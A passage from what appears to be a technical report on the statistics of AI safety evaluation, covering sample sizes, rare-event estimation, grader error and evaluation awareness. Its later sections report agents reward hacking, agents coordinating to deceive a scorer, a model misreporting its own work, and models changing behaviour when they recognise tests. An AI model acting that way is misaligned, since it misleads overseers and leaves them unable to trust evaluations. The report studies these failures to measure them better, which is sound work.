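The same suites are better suited to checking one model against a limit. Seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts needed for a 1% limit, but none has the 2,995 needed for a 0.1% limit. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would complete AdvBench without a harmful response 59% of the time.

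The audit is a calculation about sample sizes and uses only the number of prompts in each suite. The suites at the two ends of the range do not measure harmful responses, because XSTest checks whether a model refuses safe requests and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur acknowledges this but defends the comparison, arguing that developers cite all eight suites to support the same kind of claim. The power figures also assume that the two models are tested on separate samples. A developer who ran both versions on the same prompts and counted the prompts where the result changed would usually have somewhat more power.

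### Why a sharper procedure can beat a larger set

Kaur's formula also applies to red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make a model misbehave. Suppose a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine (0.9/0.1). A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 runs without a harmful response to provide the same evidence, if the harm rate were 0.1% for unsafe models and 0.05% for safe ones.

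A high success rate against unsafe models does not by itself make a failed campaign strong evidence of safety. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failed campaigns would reduce the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of only 7.6. A single failure would reduce them by more if the campaign had the same 90% success rate against unsafe models but rarely succeeded against safe ones. Developers who publish only an attack success rate leave out the success rate against safe models, which readers need to tell these two cases apart.

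The whole campaign counts as one run, even if an expert tries a hundred prompts, because each attempt builds on the one before. To learn how often a campaign succeeds against unsafe models, the developer has to try it on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur's percentages are illustrations, and finding real ones would be difficult. If an unsafe model recognised the test and behaved well, the failed campaign would look more reassuring than it should.

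Kaur's example obscures a further limit by dividing models into safe and unsafe. A failed campaign is good evidence that a skilled attacker cannot easily get the behaviour out of the model, but much weaker evidence that the behaviour does not appear by chance once in 100,000 ordinary requests.

### The older argument from software reliability

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power faced this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system whose probability of failure must be no more than one in a billion over ten hours. A system that just meets this limit has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see one failure if they ran a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

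Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed six bugs. On that trend, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. As a program becomes more reliable, the next bug takes longer to find and removing it improves reliability less.

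Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a period without failures. For a tester with no prior knowledge, the probability that a program which has run for time t₀ without failing will run for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of surviving another period as long as the test is therefore 50%. The same formula works with runs in place of hours. If a model has passed 300,000 clean runs and then receives a million requests of the same kind each day, it has a 50% chance of failing within about seven hours and a 23% chance of getting through the first day without a failure.

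A tester with good reasons to expect high reliability could start from a stronger belief. But Littlewood and Strigini show that if the requirement is a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, the tester must believe almost the whole claim before the test begins.

A good record with earlier versions gives only limited reason to believe that the next one will meet the requirement. If n earlier versions all met it and the tester knows nothing else, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer whose 26 updates in a year all met the requirement should still expect about a 1 in 28 chance that the next update falls short. Even this estimate assumes that the updates are alike and that the developer knows each one met the requirement. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a strict tester restarts the count after each fix.

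### How far it carries over to language models

The arithmetic is the same, but the requirements and testing conditions differ. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than in real use. A system with one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 1.3 years of testing. Language models fit this exception fairly well because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. If a run takes ten seconds, 1,000 copies can finish 300,000 runs in 50 minutes. A long agent task might take an hour per run, and the same number of runs would then take 12.5 days, which is most of a two-week release cycle.

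Cheap computing had already made far more testing practical for ordinary software. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that confidence therefore depends more on whether the test setup and the judgement of each result can be trusted. They also denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, though others had credited them with figures such as 1 in 10,000.

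Other difficulties are worse for language models. A failure rate applies only to a particular pattern of use, and people's requests to a general-purpose model vary widely. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) argues that developers should therefore state reliability for specified users and conditions. People may also disagree about what counts as a failure, earlier turns of a conversation can affect later ones, and a change to the service can make old evidence irrelevant.

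Zhao also cites an old finding that about a third of the faults in nine large IBM software products each appeared only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, compared with 0.2 for removing one fault that appears every five years. By the same logic, the number of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) that a developer has fixed is a poor measure of how much safer the model is in ordinary use.

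Engineers usually dealt with this problem by not relying on one piece of software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that did not let anyone assume a failure probability better than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so plants needed separate protection as well. An AI developer can likewise put a filter behind the model. With a model that fails once in 1,000 requests and a filter that misses one harmful answer in 1,000, the combined failure rate is one in a million only if the two fail independently.

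Multiplying the failure rates of a model and its filter is valid only if the two fail independently. Butler and Finelli explain why testers can rarely show this. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. A request in an unusual language or code might similarly get past both the model and the filter. A developer would still need about 3 million clean runs of the combined system to establish a failure rate of one in a million by testing alone.

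### Forecasting rare behaviour from few queries

A clean run is a crude measurement, because it doesn't show whether the model came close to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a finer one. They estimate the probability that each query produces the behaviour, even if it never does so in the test, and use the highest of these probabilities to forecast what will happen with many more queries. The method has five steps:

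1. Draw m test queries from the same source as the queries expected after release.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability p, the probability that a random answer to it shows the behaviour.
3. Convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them: log(share of queries that score at least ψ) = aψ + b.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest score among n queries, and convert that score back to a probability.

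The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and minimums. For many distributions, the highest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, in which the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when the number of queries grows tenfold. On a straight line, it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, to 2.67 at one query in 10,000 and 1.78 at one in 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is then 10^−1.78, or about 1 in 60, which is far higher than the probability for any query in the test.

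Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance so that they could compare forecasts from small samples with results from larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

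Across all the combinations of sample sizes and models, the share was 72%, and some of the misses were large. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), ranging from about 100 with 100 test queries to about 20 with 1,000. Overestimates are safer than underestimates, but 34% of the forecasts were too low and would have given false reassurance. A simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

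Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, such as a statement of which household products make chlorine gas. A model can compute that probability in a single pass without generating an answer, but the probability doesn't include any other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, a million or more in total, and looked for a keyword. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5. The experiment covered only substances for which each of 100 sampled queries succeeded less than half the time, because those are the cases a developer would want to forecast.

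The method has other weaknesses. It fits a line to ten points, so a few unusual queries can change the forecast, and it gives no margin of error. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, while a popular model may receive billions of queries. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, but real attackers change their approach when an attempt fails.

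These forecasts are typically off by a factor of 20, so a developer testing updates cannot use them to detect a 50% rise, or even a doubling, between versions. They are more useful as a warning that a behaviour absent from 1,000 test queries is likely to appear among 100,000.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* comes closest to a replication, but it estimates the probability of any harmful answer instead of the probability of a fixed sentence. It used a model to reword 309 harmful questions 25 times each, then used 30% of the resulting queries to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but this was a much easier test, because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and the random split probably put rewordings of the same question in both.

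Results can also depend heavily on phrasing. The open model Phi-4 had an estimated probability of about 1 in a million of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for one rewording of it. A developer who tested only the original wording could get 300,000 clean runs and learn almost nothing about how the model would answer the reworded question.

### Estimating a rare rate by making the behaviour common

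The estimates in that study came from importance sampling. The researchers altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then sampled from the altered model. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the alteration makes an answer 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The weighted total divided by the number of samples estimates how often the original model gives harmful answers.

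The researchers needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than with plain sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. This is relevant to Kaur's boundary, which assumes that the number of runs must increase in proportion to how rare the behaviour is. Kaur says that a procedure that did not need this increase would move the boundary.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, went further by adjusting the model's weights until the rare event became common. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest group of events in their most easily checked setting, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computation spent adjusting the weights. After that adjustment, 128 samples typically gave estimates within a factor of about 16 of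 the true probability in 95% of repetitions. However, they used small models (the larger had 2.6 billion parameters) and events whose true probability they could check, such as the appearance of particular words.

Other methods search for the inputs on which a model fails. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and found that failures clustered. In one problem, 82% of an open model's errors occurred when a certain fraction was 2/7. They reduced the number of runs by a factor of up to 156 by learning to sample such inputs more often and then correcting for the oversampling. They left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures to study, which are the ones most like a rare dangerous behaviour.

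Most of these techniques need a model's weights or a problem with adjustable parts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's answers. It starts with random prompts, keeps those that produce the most extreme answers, generates variations on them, and repeats with a higher threshold. If each of four rounds keeps one prompt in ten, answers that pass the final threshold have a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The paper estimates how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce excessively long answers, using as few as 200 evaluations.

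Length suits this method because an answer can be slightly too long, whereas many harmful acts give no sign that they are close to happening. The random prompts also look nothing like ordinary requests, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as rates in real use. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation (2026)* instead uses a model's internal activations to estimate how much probability lies in regions that lead to the rare event.

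Importance sampling can fail without any visible sign. If a model can misbehave in two ways and the altered model almost never shows the second, the estimate will usually miss the second and be too low. A high estimate is more trustworthy. The estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so it exceeds 20 times the true rate at most 5% of the time. If a developer gets an estimate of 1 in 1,000, the true rate is therefore at least 1 in 20,000 with 95% confidence. A low estimate has no matching guarantee, so a developer who needs a firm upper limit still needs the clean runs.

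## When runs carry less information than the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the 3,700 items in the running example are independent, meaning that the result on one item doesn't help predict the result on another. Many safety test sets break this assumption because their writers reword one harmful request ten ways, translate it into several languages, or set many tasks in the same simulated office. A model that refuses one wording will probably refuse most of the others, so the tenth wording adds much less information than the first.

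### Groups of similar items

Miller corrects for this with clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. It adds a term to the ordinary variance of the score:

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/n²) × sum of (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here s_i and s_j are the scores on two different items from the same group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers all such pairs, each counted in both orders. If a model does well on some whole groups and badly on others, two scores from one group usually fall on the same side of the average, so the product of their deviations from it is positive and the variance grows. If scores within a group are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

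Miller measured how much grouped questions increase the standard error on three benchmarks with Anthropic models. DROP has 9,622 reading questions about 588 passages, and its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. A nominal 95% interval that ignored the grouping would contain the true score about 48% of the time. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, which has 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages.

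A simpler formula is enough for planning. If every group has m runs, and any two runs in a group have correlation ρ, the variance is larger than for independent runs by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Survey statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would give the same information. For MGSM the design effect is 1.88 squared, or about 3.5, so its 2,500 questions give as much information as about 700 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem. If translations of harmful requests were similarly correlated, seven translations of one request would give as much information as about 2.6 separate requests.

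Repeated runs of one item also form a group. Suppose a developer runs an agent 40 times in each of 25 scenarios, and the correlation between runs within a scenario is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.3 = 12.7, so the 1,000 runs provide about as much information as 79 independent runs. The table shows the effective sample size for 25 scenarios.

| Runs per scenario | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
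|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89 | 57 | 37 |
| 40 | 204 | 79 | 41 |
| Unlimited | 250 | 83 | 42 |

At a correlation of 0.3 between runs of the same scenario, eight times as many runs raise the effective sample size by less than 40%. Writing new scenarios would help far more, although it takes more work than rerunning existing ones.

When comparing versions, a developer needs to account for the correlation between changes in score, and Miller gives a clustered formula for this too. Suppose the 3,700 items are really 370 requests in ten wordings each, and the changes within each request have a correlation of 0.3. The items then provide only as much information as 1,000 independent ones. A developer who ignores the grouping will get false alarms about 20% of the time instead of 5%. One who corrects for it will have only about 36% power, and would need about 13,700 items in groups of ten to get back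 to 80%.

If none of the 1,000 agent runs shows any cheating, the results give no information about the correlation between runs of the same scenario, and the clustered standard error is zero. The upper limit on the cheating rate is 0.3% if the runs are treated as independent and 3.7% if the correlation is assumed to be 0.3. The cautious approach is to count scenarios instead of runs. With 25 clean scenarios, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that at most 11% of scenarios of this kind would show any cheating in 40 runs.

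### What 25 scenarios can show

The security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests in December 2026. One test measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the score as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios are set in 11 environments and that each variant gets five runs.

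One variant per scenario would make 125 runs per model. The total is probably higher, because 125 runs can give a score of 0.8% or 1.6% but not the 1.1% that GPT-6.2 Sol received. The published margin of error is a better measure of the test's precision than the number of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Assuming this is a 95% interval, about 140 independent runs would give an interval of the same width.

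If the other scores have a similar effective sample size, the tracker can distinguish some models but not others. The older Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1%, about three standard errors above Opus 5.5, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that calling a model safer than its predecessor means it scored better on a set of evaluations. That claim would be justified here for this one behaviour.

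The top of the ranking is less certain. GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) is about 1.8 standard errors below Opus 5.5, and Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) is about 1.4 above it, so neither gap reaches the usual threshold of 1.96. At the bottom, Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) clearly cheat far more than the leaders, but the gap between these two only just passes the threshold, at about 2.0 standard errors. All the models face the same scenarios, so comparing them scenario by scenario might settle some of these cases.

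An unpaired test of this size on a model update would have 80% power only for a very large change, such as a rise from 4% to about 12%. The shared environments may reduce power further. If a model's weakness in one environment affects every scenario set there, the developer should group the runs by environment, which leaves only 11 groups.

An average over so few scenarios can also hide very different behaviour. An agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would an agent that cheated in one in 25 runs of every scenario. The developer might fix the first problem quickly. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which should help distinguish these cases.

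Very large tests can have the same problem. In Gray Swan's red-teaming competition of November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get various models to misbehave, an average of about 1,260 each. All 157,308 successes came from 1,179 of those people. If attempts by the same person had a correlation of just 0.01, the 5.7 million attempts would carry only as much information as about 420,000 independent ones. That is still a large sample, but it is nearly 14 times smaller, and few people would notice a correlation of 0.01.

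### Runs that influence one another

Agents can make their runs dependent by sharing information. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. One agent that cheats early could therefore affect many runs. If the correlation between runs in a network were 0.2, 256 agents would provide about as much information as five independent runs.

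Clearing the shared record between tasks may not be enough to make runs independent. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when Vaid gave them a new problem and an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Testers who want independent runs should start each one with a fresh agent and a fresh environment.

Developers should also check that runs are actually isolated. Faisal reports that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked in isolation on a cybersecurity benchmark exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the scorer. Counting them as 1,200 independent runs would have greatly overstated the evidence. A developer who wants to study how agents behave together should count networks rather than agents, and many small networks are usually better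 than one large one.

### Few runs and rates near zero

Even when runs are independent, the usual margin of error can be badly wrong. Miller recommends an interval of the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. Miller notes that the theorem requires many questions. For a rare behaviour, however, the expected number of failures matters more than the number of questions.

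With 300 runs and a true failure rate of 1%, the developer expects three failures. Counts that low do not follow a bell curve, because they cannot go below zero. A low count also makes the estimated standard error too small. Zero failures in 300 runs gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which would mean the model never fails, and one failure gives an interval from −0.3% to 1.0%. When the true rate is 1%, these nominal 95% intervals contain it only about 80% of the time.

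An exact interval avoids the approximation. Its upper end is the failure rate at which a count at or below the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which a count at or above it would occur equally often. For no failures in 300 runs the interval goes from 0% to 1.2%, and for one failure from 0.01% to 1.8%. The rule of three gives 1.0% for no failures because it puts the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. Exact intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, and usually more often, so they are slightly wider than necessary.

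A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which failure rates seem plausible before the test. If the prior treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, x failures in n runs give a beta distribution for the failure rate, with parameters x + 1 and n − x + 1. One failure in 300 runs then gives a 95% interval from 0.08% to 1.8%, close to the exact interval.

The Bayesian method can also answer more directly whether the new version is worse. In the earlier example, the old version gave 5 harmful responses in 500 runs and the new one gave 8 in 500. With the same flat priors, there is a 79% probability that the new version is worse, and a probability of just over half that it is worse by more than half a percentage point, which fairly reflects how weak the evidence is. However, the choice of prior matters a lot for rare behaviours. After 300 clean runs, the flat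 prior still gives an average estimate of 1 failure in 302, which is far too pessimistic if the developer has good reason to expect 1 in 100,000. Using the previous version's record as the prior would fix this, but it would assume that the new version behaves like the old one, which is much of what the test is supposed to check.

Exact methods show that a very small test can be adequate when the change is very large. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tests whether models can break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The exact interval for 12 successes in 12 attempts is wide, from 74% to 100%. But if GPT-5.6 Sol also made 12 attempts, two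 equally capable models would produce a split this extreme less than one time in a million.

The McNemar test cannot find a statistically significant decline at the 5% level with fewer than five flips, because even four flips that all go from safe to harmful have a 1 in 16 chance of happening by luck. At a flip rate of 1.5%, a set of 300 prompts produces fewer than five flips about half the time, and the test then cannot detect a decline even if every flip is from safe to harmful.

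### When the test conditions change

A model's score can also change because of the computers that run it. Kübler and colleagues explain that the hardware, the software and even the other requests a server processes in the same batch can affect how numbers are rounded, and so change the model's answers.

This can happen at more points when a model reasons at length. Kübler and colleagues cite Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning models' accuracy differed by up to 9% between set-ups that should have been equivalent. Bjarnason and colleagues provide the best measurement for agents. Their ten passes through the same coding tasks differed by up to 6 points, though that figure includes ordinary variation in the model's answers.

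Rounding errors probably add little bias, since they can push an answer either way. A condition that affects a whole pass through the test, such as a slow server or a broken tool, is more worrying. Suppose such conditions shift each pass's harmful-response rate by a typical 0.2 percentage points. In the running example, the standard error of the difference rises from 0.2 to about 0.35 points, and a developer who doesn't know this gets false alarms 17% of the time. Adding items to the same pass would not solve this, because even with unlimited items the smallest detectable rise would be about 0.7 points, more than the half point the developer wants to catch.

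The remedy is to run both versions at the same time, on the same machines, in mixed order, so that most shifts affect both equally. Spreading the runs over several sessions also helps. Reusing the old version's stored results would halve the number of new runs, but a shift since those results were collected can then be mistaken for a difference between the versions. A compromise that needs fewer runs than a full repeat is to rerun the old version on part of the test set and check that its score has not changed.

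Time limits and tool failures usually make an agent look safer than it is, because an agent that stops early has less opportunity to do harm. If the previous version's rate was 1.0% and a third of the new version's runs crashed before the harmful step, a true rate of 1.5% would look like 1.0%, and the developer would see no change. Dropping the crashed runs doesn't always solve this, because long runs crash more often and may also offer the most opportunities for misbehaviour.

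A single lost run can matter in a small test. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 attempts in AISI's test before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the 12th, EconoTimes reports. Leaving out the 12th attempt gives an interval from 72% to 100% for the success rate, while counting it as a failure gives 62% to 99.8%. The conclusion is the same either way, but it might not be in a closer case. Developers should decide before the test which failures justify a rerun, apply the rule to both versions, and report how many runs they lost for each version.

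### Planning with the wrong variance

Every sample size the formula gives depends on a variance that the developer has to guess. A common shortcut is to rerun the test a few times and use the spread of the scores. Wang points out that this misses the variation from the choice of items. The resulting estimate is also imprecise, since with five reruns the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Wang gets a better estimate from the same runs by using the results on individual questions.

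The wrong formula can make confidence intervals too narrow or too wide. Miller found that the published intervals for the Llama 3 models are probably too narrow for reading tests, because they do not account for the grouping of questions. The intervals tend to be too wide for tests that give partial credit, because they use a formula meant for scores of 0 or 1.

Borrowing a flip rate from another pair of models is also risky. Wang's rule of thumb implies that about 25% of items flip between two models that each get half the questions right, while Kübler and colleagues put the typical figure for a compressed model at about 10%. A developer who used Wang's rule to plan a test of compression would make 2.5 times as many runs as necessary, which only wastes money. Planning for 10% when 25% of items flip is worse, because power drops from 80% to about 47%.

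In the running example, the developer planned for a flip rate of 1.5%. With harmful-response rates of 1% and 1.5%, the flip rate could be as high as 2.5%. At that rate, 3,700 items would give about 61% power, and reaching 80% power would take about 6,200 items.

The developer can correct this partway through. After running both versions on the first 1,000 items, it counts the flips without looking at their direction. If it finds 25 instead of the expected 15, it raises the planned total to 6,200 items, including the first 1,000. This does not increase the false-alarm rate when the items are independent. If the update has not changed the harmful-response rate, each flip is equally likely to go either way, so the number of flips does not help predict whether the final result will be an alarm.

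That argument no longer holds once the developer looks at the direction of the flips. Adding items only when the new version seems slightly worse, or stopping when it seems fine, changes the error rates and requires a sequential test. The developer also shouldn't replace the half-point rise it wants to detect with whatever rise appears in the first 1,000 items, because that early estimate is mostly noise.

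For rare behaviours, it is better to start the main test and update the plan as flips come in, because a separate pilot study is rarely worthwhile. Estimating the flip rate to within a quarter of its value takes about 60 flips, or around 4,000 items at a flip rate of 1.5%, which is more than the number planned for the main test. The 25 flips in the example are consistent with flip rates from 1.6% to 3.7%, so the developer should check again after perhaps 3,000 items. If the items are grouped, the developer can estimate the correlation within groups at the same time and use it to decide whether to spend the remaining budget on more runs or on new scenarios.

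## Errors that more runs do not remove

Independent items and better planning reduce random error, the part of a result that would change if the developer repeated the test. Bias is the part that would stay the same. It comes from the way the test works, and it does not shrink as the number of runs n grows:

expected squared error = (variance of one run) / n + bias²

Suppose a model gives harmful responses in 1.5% of runs and the grader misses a third of them, so the observed rate averages 1.0%. If the grader flags 5 responses in 500 runs, the 95% interval is 0.3% to 2.3%, which includes the true rate. If it flags 500 in 50,000, the interval narrows to 0.9% to 1.1% and excludes the true rate, so the larger test is more misleading.

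### Grader mistakes

Two numbers describe a grader that gives yes-or-no verdicts. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. If the true harmful-response rate is θ,

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × false-positive rate

When harm is rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce more flags than the real harm does. If a grader has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, an update that doubles the true rate of harm from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the observed rate from 1.09% to 1.18%. The number of flags rises by only 8% because 92% of the flags on the old version were false positives.

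The table shows how many runs per version are needed to detect this doubling, assuming separate samples, a one-sided 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power.

| Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 18,500 |
| 90% | 0% | 20,600 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 35,800 |
| 100% | 1% | 143,000 |
| 90% | 1% | 175,000 |

False positives cause almost all of the increase. If a grader missed half of all harmful responses but wrongly flagged only one harmless response in 10,000, the evaluation would need about 42,000 runs, a quarter of the number in the bottom row. The effect is smaller for more common behaviours. In the running example, where the rate rises from 1% to 1.5%, the grader in the bottom row roughly doubles the number of runs needed per version, from 6,100 to 12,900.

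A developer could also raise the measured rate of the behaviour by counting borderline responses as harmful. Kaur points out that the scoring rule defines the event, so a stricter rule can make a category common enough for a feasible test to measure. But the result then describes borderline responses, which may not rise and fall with the serious ones.

### Correcting the grader with human labels

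If people label a sample of responses, the developer can estimate the grader's two error rates and solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model graders and adds a confidence interval and a method for choosing which responses people should label. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often. A small J magnifies every error in the numerator.

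The correction works badly for rare behaviours. Suppose people label 1,000 harmless responses to estimate the 1% false-positive rate. The standard error of that estimate is 0.31 percentage points, about three times the true harmful-response rate of 0.1%. If the estimate were 1.1%, the corrected rate would be negative.

Having people check every response that the grader flags is usually cheaper than adding runs. With 20,600 runs per version, the grader would flag about 225 responses from the old version and 245 from the new one. Checking these 470 responses would remove the false positives and save the developer more than 150,000 extra runs per version. The measured rates would still be a tenth too low, because nobody would check the harmful responses that the grader missed.

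Human reviewers also make mistakes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating and at first taking the flagged runs for grader errors, because the model's account of its work was plausible. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. Reviewers should therefore check what an agent did as well as its description of what it did, preferably without knowing which version produced the output.

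Replacing the grader between releases can reverse the result of a comparison. If the true rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% while a new grader halves the false-positive rate to 0.5%, the observed rate falls from 1.09% to 0.68%. The developer can avoid this by keeping the old version's full responses and grading both versions with the new grader. This requires no new runs of the old model and no new human labels for its responses. If the grader is a commercial model, the developer should also pin it to an exact version.

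### Evaluation awareness

Even a perfect grader can only score how the model behaves in the test. If a model recognises the test in a share a of runs and behaves differently in those runs,

observed rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

Suppose that neither version of a model ever misbehaves when it recognises a test. The old version recognises 10% of tests and misbehaves in 1% of the other runs. The new version recognises 40% of tests and misbehaves in 1.5% of the other runs. Both versions then misbehave in 0.9% of all test runs, so more runs would not show the developer a difference, although users would face 50% more harmful behaviour.

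Models' awareness of being tested can change substantially between versions. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn) describes a jump from 2% to 20.6%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports research by the Singapore lab Neo Research in which Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% in the same research, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026).

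For Anthropic's figures, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a grader then scores how far awareness of the test shaped what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compiles the results. Awareness was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

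Counting the runs in which a model writes that it is being tested underestimates how often it recognises a test, because a model can recognise one without saying so in writing. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* cites a case in which Anthropic's Mythos recognised a test with no trace of this in its written reasoning. The problem may be growing, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A fall in stated awareness from one version to the next could therefore mean only that the newer model writes down less of its reasoning.

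None of these percentages measures how much awareness changes the harmful-response rate, or in which direction. cheema's main criticism of the Mythos 5.2 system card is that it gives almost no estimate of either. An earlier Anthropic system card, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, included a test of this effect. When researchers suppressed one of the model's internal representations of being tested, misaligned behaviour rose moderately. Random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects, so the rise probably came from the loss of awareness.

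OpenAI's measurements show a bias in the other direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six models made the right decision less often in evaluations than in comparable situations in real use, so the evaluations made them look less safe than they were.

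Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's correct objective and telling it an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. A developer who measured only whether a model recognises tests would miss this effect.

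The clearest example of awareness of being tested affecting a comparison comes from peralice, who took a task designed to tempt models to cheat and added one line stating that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line therefore doubled the new version's apparent improvement over the old one, from 23 percentage points to 46.

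peralice calls the result very tentative, and it comes from one artificial task. It does not necessarily conflict with OpenAI's finding, because the added line also gave away part of what the test was measuring. A developer could run this kind of check on both versions at every update. If the added line has a much larger effect on one version than on the other, the developer should not read the difference between their ordinary scores as a difference in safety.

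### Capability scores that depend on the effort

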